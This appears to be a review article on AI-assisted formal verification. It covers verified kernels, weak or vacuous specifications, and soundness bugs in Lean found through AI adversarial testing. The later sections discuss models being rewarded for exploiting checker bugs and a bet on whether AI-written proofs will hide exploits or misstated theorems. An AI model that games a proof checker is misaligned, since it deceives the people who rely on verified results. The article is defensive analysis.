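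To catch such differences, the agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or 16% of the code that Andrews and Zhang counted. Passing the tests makes it likely that a copy matches the original on ordinary inputs, but the tests can easily miss differences on rare ones. If a copy differed from the original on one input in a million, 50,000 random tests would reveal it only about 5% of the time.

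The project was still very good at finding bugs. It led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code could crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Anyone can confirm a bug found this way by running Python, so it doesn't matter if the copy is imperfect.

Human involvement was lowest in Lean Squad, an automated workflow that Syme (2026) presented in April. With almost no human labour, its agents studied a codebase, chose what to specify, wrote the specifications and proved theorems in Lean. On three codebases they produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are the more convincing result, because the system itself chose what to prove, so the number of theorems is a poor measure of how much of the autopilot's important behaviour they cover.

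*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes a similar argument about another case. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. He got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts, for bugs and race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which parallel tasks run. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs are real and consider this an excellent way to find them, but they argue that such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. Their company sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed, but their point is sound. A formalization that misses part of the program can still expose bugs in the rest, but it can't show that the whole program is correct.

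### Several processors at once

Most of the programs so far take an input, produce an output and stop. Parsers, compression and cryptographic arithmetic work like this, and they suit verification because each run is independent and people can briefly state what the result should be. An operating system, by contrast, runs continuously, responds to people and devices, and has several processor cores changing its data at the same time.

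Suppose two cores each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. The error appears only with certain timings. If eight cores each take ten steps, their steps can occur in more than 10⁶⁶ orders, and a proof has to cover all of them.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, did this for xv6, a small Unix-like system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. They used concurrent separation logic, in which each part of the proof owns some of the memory and no other part may touch it. Shared data belongs to a lock and has an invariant. For a list of free memory pages, for example, the invariant could be that no page on the list is in use. A core that takes the lock may assume the invariant holds and may break it while working, but must restore it before releasing the lock.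 Each function then needs only one proof, however many cores are running, because the other cores can't interfere with the data while one core holds the lock.

The final theorem describes what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. Even this simple guarantee depends on nearly everything in the kernel, including memory protection, interrupts and scheduling. The theorem also covers power failures. If the user saves a word in a file and restarts the machine, a later command to search the file must find the word. The theorem covers only certain commands. If the user overwrites the shell program with junk, the theorem allows any output, but the kernel must still protect itself.

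The work took 102 days, including building the framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. seL4's proof took 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools. The comparison is loose because the two theorems differ and the xv6 figure is in calendar time. xv6 was in some respects harder to verify, because its designers had not planned for verification, it runs on several cores, and the proof goes down to the machine code.

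Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not read the proofs, which Claude Code helped to write, but they laid out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their already long paper. The project took far more human labour than Lean Squad, which needed almost none, but it produced a much more meaningful theorem. Zeldovich also worked on the Anthropic study, so the two results are not entirely independent.

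The xv6 theorem is a safety property, meaning that it rules out bad behaviour without requiring good behaviour. A system that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that one can run xv6 and see that it responds, but they have not proved that every process keeps making progress or that one process can't learn another's secrets. Both guarantees matter a great deal for a system that many people share.

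### Several machines at once

When programs communicate over a network, somebody may also read or change the messages on the way. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of the protocol and connected them to the unmodified machine code for ARM processors. One property is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that the conversation becomes secure again some time after a theft.

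These properties are much harder to state than "does not crash". People guided an agent that wrote the specifications, and autonomous agents then wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Anyone relying on the result has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is a small fraction of the total, but it is still about as long as a few novels, and few people read the language it is written in.

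There is less evidence for distributed systems, such as replicated databases, in which many machines must agree even when some fail, than for exchanges between devices like Signal's protocol. The nearest recent example is a blockchain client described on category.xyz. Its developers wanted to prove that accounts would always be able to pay their transaction fees. They modeled the design in Rocq before anyone had written the code, and found a bug in it within a few weeks. Later they proved that the C++ function that checks whether accounts can pay is equivalent to the model. This proof closes the gap between model and code that Lean Squad and the CPython project leave open, but it covers only one function, not a network of machines reaching agreement.

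Large applications with graphical interfaces, such as browsers and office software, are also missing from these projects. They use many threads, load shared code and depend on outside services, all of which the Anthropic model excludes. The xv6 proof shows that AI-assisted verification can now handle concurrency, at least for a small system with two experts closely involved. For a browser, even deciding what to prove would be hard. "Does not crash" would still be a meaningful theorem, but no RFC or one-line equation defines most of what users want from a browser.

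## Can a proof be trusted when a machine wrote the specification?

Here is a specification for a function that takes a list of whole numbers `xs` and returns a sorted list `ys`:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
```

It requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input would not help much, since the program could return a list of zeros. Even requiring it to contain the same numbers leaves a hole. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output 1, 1, 3 has the right length, is in order, and contains only 1s and 3s, as the input does. The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing as often as before:

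```
ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. With both lines in place, the only possible output for 3, 1, 3 is 1, 3, 3.

Most programmers would spot this gap, because they know what sorting means. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the specification, the program and the proof. A weak specification makes the proof easier, and the verifier can't check it against any other statement of what the user wanted.

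### How a specification goes wrong

The sorting function can illustrate the main kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| True of every program | The output's length is at least 0 | Any program that stops without an error verifies |
| Missing cases | The input must have no repeated numbers | The program may do anything with 3, 1, 3 |
| Impossible assumption | The input must be empty and also longer than 5 | There is no input left to prove anything about |
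| Wrong definition | "In order" compares only the first two numbers | 1, 2, 0 counts as sorted |
| Wrong model of the machine | Memory never runs out | The real program can fail on a long list |

An impossible assumption makes every conclusion provable, and logicians call the resulting theorem vacuously true. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from a test by Cornish and colleagues, who gave translation models deliberately wrong steps. One step was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. One model translated the step into Lean but made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false step became a provable theorem. All the specially trained translation models in the test silently corrected errors like this, and those best at translating true statements did it most.

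A wrong formal description can look very professional. In another case that Tolmach and Klaus discuss, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep several machines in agreement. Claude returned essentially the description from the original Raft paper. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on whether they matched the code.

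### Programs that verify without proving much

How often do verified programs have specifications this weak? Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three ways in which a verified program can disappoint:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts it, but the program's postconditions never refer to the specification.
- The postconditions do refer to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

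Suppose a method should return the largest number in a list, and a separate file correctly defines "largest". Dafny checks the method's answer against that definition only if the method has an `ensures` line that mentions it. Even with that line, if the definition instead required only a result of at least 0, the method could return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

The first experiment reproduced a 2025 method for writing Python programs through Dafny, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all. Dafny checked, for example, that these programs would stop, but not that they would return the right answer. Most of them did return it, since 92.6% of all attempts passed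 the ordinary tests.

The experiment shows how little "99.1% verified" can mean, but it is poor evidence about how well the model could write specifications if asked. The prompt, copied from the original method, showed the model an example with no postcondition, and the model may just have followed it. The 1.9% figure also leaves out another 3.4% of the accepted programs, which had postconditions written out in full instead of by reference. Vempaty and colleagues point out that these may be meaningful.

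The second experiment is better evidence on that. Vempaty and colleagues ran their own system on 687 competition problems in Rust from the VeriContest benchmark, with ten attempts at each. The system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification.

| Stage | Programs remaining |
|---|---|
| Attempts | 6,870 |
| Every component verified | 1,545 |
| Also passed hidden tests | 1,316 |
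| Specification also passed its own checks | 535 |

Of the fully verified programs, 14.8% failed the hidden tests, and 11.5% failed on a second set of Rust problems. Bad specifications are one possible cause. The translation from Dafny to Rust could also have introduced errors, or the programs could have been too slow, as many of AxDafny's were.

The fall from 1,316 to 535 is more worrying, because all 1,316 programs gave the right answers on the hidden tests, yet about 60% of them had specifications that failed the checks. One check requires the precondition to be equivalent to the benchmark's own, so it may reject some reasonable alternatives, as CLEVER did with empty lists. Even so, a correct program with a proof can easily have a specification that an incorrect program would also satisfy.

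### The dispute over SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube, a system from the company Succinct, produces short cryptographic proofs that a RISC-V program ran correctly. Each processor instruction has a set of equations, and the system accepts a step of the program only if the numbers describing that step satisfy them. If the equations were too loose, somebody could prove a false result. This matters because blockchains that handle a lot of money use Succinct's proofs. In October 2025, *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* announced that Succinct and the security firm Nethermind had verified the equations for 62 instructions in Lean, against the official RISC-V specification. A later Succinct announcement, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, called this "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints".

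*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, Ethereum Foundation, 2026) reports complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62. The other eleven had various problems.

| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| SLTI | The theorem's assumptions contradict each other |
| JALR | The theorem assumes away some valid inputs |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The theorem describes loading one byte instead of two or four, and the proof is unfinished |
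| LB, LBU | The theorem is right, but the proof is unfinished |
| LD, LUI, AUIPC | There is no theorem |

The SLTI instruction compares a number with a constant. One assumption in its theorem required a certain value to be 0, and another required the same value to be 1. Gunton traces this contradiction to a copy-and-paste error from the section on a similar instruction. The intended theorem was easy to prove with the assumption corrected, so the equations for SLTI were already right.

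SP1's equations for the JALR instruction were wrong. JALR adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000. SP1 didn't set the last digit to 0 and required the sum to be divisible by 4, so it could not handle this valid jump. The theorem also assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, which excluded exactly the cases where the bug appears. RISC-V's official test suite exposed the bug. It could have let somebody crash the system but not prove a false result, and Succinct fixed it after Gunton's team reported it.

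Succinct had stated many limits in its announcement. For example, it said that the machinery linking the equations of different instructions was unproved and that nothing had yet been proved about memory consistency. Gunton credits the company for this but still calls parts of the announcement misleading. That seems fair, because the stated limits did not reveal that three of the listed instructions had no theorem.

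The episode also shows that AI can help find such faults. After the JALR bug was found, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether each was reasonable under the RISC-V specification. This audit found the contradiction in SLTI and the wrong sizes in the load instructions. *SP1 Lean*, a later project to verify the same system, leaves fewer gaps. Its proofs that accepted steps are correct are all finished, and it also proves that the equations in Lean exactly match those in the Rust code. It still lacks a few proofs that the system accepts every valid step, and it does not yet cover the system as a whole.

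### Statements that run to thousands of lines

Checking a statement can become a large problem in mathematics. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about how to interpret claims of that kind, starts with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a, b and c can be any natural numbers. The real theorem requires them to be positive. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the two-line version is false.

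A mistake that makes a statement impossible to prove is fairly harmless, because the failed attempts to prove it would lead people to the error. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, since the proof succeeds and there is no failure to alert anyone.

Both kinds of mistake matter for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalized with AI in 2026. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The theorem sorts them into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom's statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considered Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement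 was right.

A proof of the classification of finite simple groups can help check the definitions in the theorem's statement. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject every proof of it. But if a definition were so broad that it covered every group, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept a proof of it. A successful proof is therefore good evidence that the definitions don't leave out a group, but no evidence that they aren't too broad.

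Formally stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks many of the necessary definitions.

The Lean code released with a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the one in the paper's title. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

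### Does the formal proof support the written one?

OpenAI also published a paper and a Lean proof showing that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but argue that it gives no assurance about the argument in OpenAI's paper.

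One of their examples shows how this can happen. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write the proof in Lean. That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. ChatGPT used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted the proof even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

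In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues compared two steps with the closest Lean code. The first step bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation with a function F on its right-hand side. The paper bounds the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives, while the Lean version uses m + 5. They differ because both proofs sum infinitely many terms, which shrink like a third power in the paper but like a fourth power in Lean, and the faster decay requires one more derivative of F. The second step bounds an effect of the pressure, for which the Lean code has a different bound and a different proof.

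Neither comparison reveals an error in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether its argument is correct. They show that two claims need separate evidence. The first is that the formal theorem has a proof, which Lean has checked. The second is that the written argument is right, and checking that still takes a human reader or a much more faithful translation. The first claim is enough for anyone who only wants to know whether solutions can become infinite, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with m + 4 derivatives can't rely on Lean for it.

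For software, it usually matters less whether the formal proof matches a written argument, because users seldom care why a program is correct. The theorem still has to be the one they needed, which depends on translating the requirements faithfully.

### Harder than any computable problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than any computational problem. Suppose a textbook takes a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

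p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, there is none, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. An obvious Lean translation would still pass. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the textbook failed to define.

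A perfect translator would therefore have to know whether n exists. A computer can search for a solution for one value of n, but the search never ends if there is none. Deciding whether it will end is as hard as Turing's problem of deciding whether a program stops. To determine whether *any* n lacks a solution, the translator would need to answer infinitely many such questions. Bastounis and colleagues prove that with nine or more unknowns, even a machine that could solve Turing's problem could not always determine this. They then add further layers of "for every" and "there is" to construct definitions at every finite level of a standard scale of difficulty. This is what they mean by "harder than any computational problem".

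The result applies to a translator that must always either produce a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. A real translator can also report that it has no answer. It could translate the remark as "if such an n exists, then …" and leave the author to prove that n exists. Human translators face the same limit and still translate textbooks. Like Turing's theorem, the result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translators go wrong on ordinary text.

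AI translations of mathematics into formal statements often go wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The project reported that it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who examined them could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had used other AI models for most of its checks that the translations were faithful. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study, in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. Better models and checks could reduce these failures, since they have little to do with undecidable definitions.

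### Ways to check a specification

The easiest check is to try the specification on examples. Four wrong outputs for sorting 3, 1, 3 are an empty list; 0, 0, 0; 1, 1, 3; and 3, 3, 1. A specification that requires only that the output be in order rejects just 3, 3, 1, but adding the requirement that the output be a rearrangement of the input makes it reject all four.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) gives each postcondition two scores, the share of correct outputs it accepts and the share of altered outputs it rejects. A postcondition that is always true scores 1.0 on the first and 0.0 on the second. The verifier must also prove that the precondition allows the input, so a precondition that no input can satisfy scores 0.0 on the second too. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers off by one, and the share that a specification rejects is used as a reward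 in training. *VeriContest* (2026) combines such tests with expert review.

Another method is to put bugs into a correct program and check whether the specification rejects the altered versions. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes simple changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus or "and" with "or", and subtler ones made by a language model. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) keeps only altered programs that fail the original tests, because some changes don't affect what the program does. But if neither the tests nor the specification covers some case, a bug there passes the tests, and the benchmark discards the altered program that would have exposed the gap in the specification.

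Examples catch many weak postconditions, as the tests in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* showed, but in CLEVER they missed most of the faulty specifications that AI agents later found.

Having two people or models formalize the same request separately can reveal ambiguities, because if the results are not equivalent, at least one of them may have misread it. The evidence for this method is thinner. Claude's alternative readings of CLEVER's tasks rarely matched the reference, so disagreements may be too common to be a useful warning. Agreement isn't conclusive either, because models can make the same errors, such as the silent corrections in Cornish and colleagues' test. Models that only judge a specification also miss errors. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, they missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for Verus. The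 second formalization is more valuable if it comes from a different source, like the official RISC-V model whose tests exposed SP1's JALR bug.

Somebody has to read the statement, so it helps to keep it short. Gunton recommends a few theorems about the whole system instead of dozens about its parts. Rute (2025) recommends "challenge files", which contain a theorem with its proof left blank, so that everyone can check proofs against the same statement. A tool called Comparator can confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly that theorem, but Rute warns that the statement itself could be wrong.

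Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes such an audit. Succinct used Claude to formalize the main theorems from about 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments. Claude wrote the proofs with little help, and the work exposed an error in the original paper, which had claimed a slightly stronger form of privacy than one protocol provides. Most of the human effort went into the definitions and theorem statements, which took dozens of rounds of review. Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like confusing "every lock has a key" with "one key opens every lock". It also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, so the theorem would have guaranteed security only against weak attackers.

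The team found most of these problems only after Claude built a page showing each English statement beside its Lean version. Even so, Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

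## Can the proof checker withstand AI systems that search for its flaws?

Even when the statement is exactly right, a proof is worthless if the checker accepted it by mistake. To prevent this, designers of proof assistants have long kept the kernel small enough for experts to read carefully. As recently as May 2026, Klaus and colleagues wrote that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof.

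This argument depends on who is writing the proofs. A kernel can have a soundness bug for years without doing any harm if its users are all trying to write real proofs, because they would only hit the bug by accident. But reinforcement learning rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, whatever the reason. Suppose a model attempts a theorem 32 times, and the only attempt that passes does so because of a bug. DeepSeek's weighting would give that attempt a weight of about +5.6, so training would strongly reinforce the trick. If the theorem is false, the model can earn a reward only through a bug.

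### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a small proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone with a proof of it can "prove" the Collatz conjecture, its negation or anything else. Lean's developers pushed a fix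 one hour after Gopinathan reported the bug, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026).

Kumar co-wrote Candle, a verified proof checker for a different logic. He published the disproof as part of launching a company that uses Candle, not to pass off a false result.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type lists the ways to build its members. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by another list. A nested inductive type uses another inductive type in its definition, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites nested definitions into a simpler form, and in some unusual cases it dropped part of the definition before checking it. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the programming, not in the rules of Lean's logic. Lean code written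 in the normal way could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the code makes the missing check. But metaprograms, which are programs that construct definitions and proofs, can send a definition straight to the kernel.

Nanoda also performed the check that Lean's kernel was missing, but it had an unrelated flaw. Jeremy Chen had reported that flaw, and a fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof needed both flaws, because Lean's kernel skipped a part of the proof that only nanoda before the fix would accept. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was a port of the kernel's.

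Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, has suggested that both flaws were discovered at about the same time because models had just become good enough to find them.

### The bug hunt

Other events that summer fit Breitner's explanation. On July 22, three days before Kumar's disproof, Lean's developers fixed another soundness bug, which Lean (2026) credits to Patrick Hulin "with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol". After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and they found several more mistakes.

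Careful users export a proof to a file and check it with a fresh copy of the kernel, with none of the author's code running. The more serious of these bugs can let a bad proof pass even this check. Others need a hostile metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0, released on August 10, list twelve changes to the kernel.

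| Change to the kernel | Number |
|---|---|
| Fixes a soundness bug that could also fool a recheck of the exported proof | 2 |
| Fixes a definite or possible soundness bug that an exported proof can't exploit | 4 |
| Fixes a mistake with no known effect on soundness | 2 |
| Adds further checks as a precaution | 4 |

The Collatz bug is one of the two in the first row. De Moura published a second postmortem, about the whole bug hunt, on August 24. According to Lean's notes, the September release fixed three soundness issues that AI adversarial testing had found. A security notice on Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying, "This is going to keep happening." According to the notice, this matters even when a proof's author is honest, because a project could download a package containing a malicious metaprogram and rely on its false results.

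Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody told it to. This is somewhat reassuring, but a successful exploit would look like a proof, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most kinds of misbehaviour.

Checked proofs still compare well with unchecked ones. Xena counts three retractions because of a sign error among the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, and all three were among the papers without Lean code.

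### Is the kernel too big?

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, thinks the problem lies in the design of systems like Lean. In the design he favours, only the kernel's functions can create a theorem, and each applies a rule of logic. Other code can be unreliable, because it can create theorems only by calling these functions. The system therefore doesn't need to keep the whole proof after establishing the theorem. Lean does keep it, which takes a lot of memory, and a common justification is that a second program can then check it. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objects that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The independent checker nanoda also failed in the Collatz case.

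Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel contains, including built-in inductive types. Isabelle's developers derived inductive types and recursive functions from a few basic principles, in work that Paulson compares to breaking rocks. Because Isabelle's kernel checks every step of these derivations, a mistake in one can't lead to a contradiction, whereas a mistake in Lean's kernel code for inductive types can, as the Collatz bug showed. Several soundness bugs in Rocq also came from complicated kernel features. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care mainly about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have had fewer, or Candle, the verified checker that Kumar co-wrote.

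De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because fooling both kernels took two distinct bugs and users with an up-to-date nanoda were safe. He also reports that nanoda caught all the bugs found with Selsam's help. This only partly answers the objection Paulson had published two days earlier, because people found these bugs by looking for them, and nobody had tried to use one to pass off a false theorem.

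Stored proofs also help when a proof's author may be hostile. Some people proposed restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send the kernel a malformed definition. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself, in a separate process, so it needs a stored proof that it can read.

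How much protection a second kernel adds depends on how independent it is of the first. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each kernel, the chance of finding one in both is 1%. If the second kernel copies code from the first, that chance can be close to 10%, and lean4lean would not have helped against the Collatz bug. Even with separate code, a model that is good at finding flaws in one kernel is probably good at finding them in the other. However, the attacker needs two flaws that a single proof can exploit together.

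Paulson's point about complexity seems the stronger of his two, and Lean's developers are partly acting on it. Arthur Adjedj is working on a plan to renovate Lean's kernel and on simpler kernels. Breitner has written a tool that builds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the result behaves correctly, which is much the sort of derivation Paulson recommends.

### A kernel with its own proof

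Lean 4.35.0 includes a command that exports a project's proofs and rechecks them in a sandbox, which keeps hostile code away from the rest of the machine. A stricter mode also checks the proofs with four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. Two of the four other kernels are themselves verified (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

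The first is con-leche, which Claude wrote in Lean and proved consistent under heavy supervision by Breitner. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member. The type of natural numbers, for example, becomes the set of natural numbers. Statements are types too, with their proofs as members, and `False` becomes the empty set. The theorem is that such an interpretation exists for every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts. This rules out con-leche accepting a proof of `False`, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

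This rules out every programming mistake in the checking algorithm that could let in a false theorem, including ones nobody has thought of. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic might be contradictory. Con-leche is still fast despite being verified. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Breitner had first tried a less ambitious approach, asking Claude on July 30 for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory while it ran. If it simplified one expression to another, for instance, it would also have to prove that both stood for the same set. After a few weeks the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra proving made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche avoids this extra work because its proof covers every possible run in advance.

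By October 15, eleven weeks after that first request, con-leche was part of Lean. Mario Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean had already been going for years, and de Moura expected it to finish within a few months. Comparing the two timelines is a little unfair to Carneiro, since con-leche's proof follows his interpretation of Lean's logic. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, came out in November, people rushed to check it with con-leche.

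### What users still have to trust

The proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is consistent if and only if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, attributes this result to Benjamin Werner and Carneiro. If an attacker found a contradiction in this extended set theory, the consequences would reach well beyond Lean.

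The verification of con-leche is also circular, because the official Lean kernel checked its proof. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof happened to depend on the bug or Claude had deliberately exploited it.

The practical risk is probably greater in the software Con-leche depends on. Its proof covers its algorithm, but Lean's compiler turns that algorithm into machine code, which relies on Lean's runtime, including a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The runtime has had bugs, such as a buffer overflow exposed by fuzzing lean-zip. According to *who watches the watchers*, a 156-byte file was enough to trigger it.

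In September a security company used GPT-5.6 to find another flaw, in a function that cuts a piece out of a text, and produced a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the kernel was not at fault. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds the compiler and the runtime to the trusted base.

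Con-ron, the second verified kernel, addresses this problem. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's runtime and Rust's, so a proof that passes both kernels is very unlikely to have been accepted because of a runtime bug. But con-ron also depends on Aeneas representing the Rust code correctly in Lean. The two kernels also share a consistency theorem, so a mistake in how it is stated would affect both.

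These checks must also keep up with the volume of proof. Xena describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem on a personal machine, which quickly ran out of memory. The job needed temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. De Moura mentions a project of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion, and says the current way of running external kernels won't scale that far.

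The repairs are also specific to Lean. Breitner noticed a rise in reported bugs in other proof assistants, and Anthropic's no-crash proofs depend on Rocq. A model trained against Dafny or Verus, which have no small kernel, would have more places to look for flaws.

### A bet on how quickly experts would notice

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256, payable to charity, on whether, within a year, experts would take at least 48 hours to find a flaw in an AI-written Lean proof. The proof must pass Comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a fixed statement, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must spend some time examining and discussing it on Lean's public forum. The flaw can be an exploited bug or a subtly misstated theorem.

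The affirmative bettor, who has worked in cybersecurity, argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on formal proofs, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. More capable models will cheat in ways that are harder to see, and people are bad at spotting tricks in deliberately confusing code.

The other bettor, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, agrees with much of this. He expects more soundness bugs, expects AI systems to exploit them, and worries about small tricks hidden in enormous proofs. But he thinks exploits tend to be fragile, so one that gets past the kernel will look wrong when examined another way. For example, if someone writes the malformed definition from the Collatz disproof back out as ordinary Lean text, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Investigators could automate that test and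 run it on every definition in a project. They can also safely examine an exported proof, because it is only data and contains none of the author's code.

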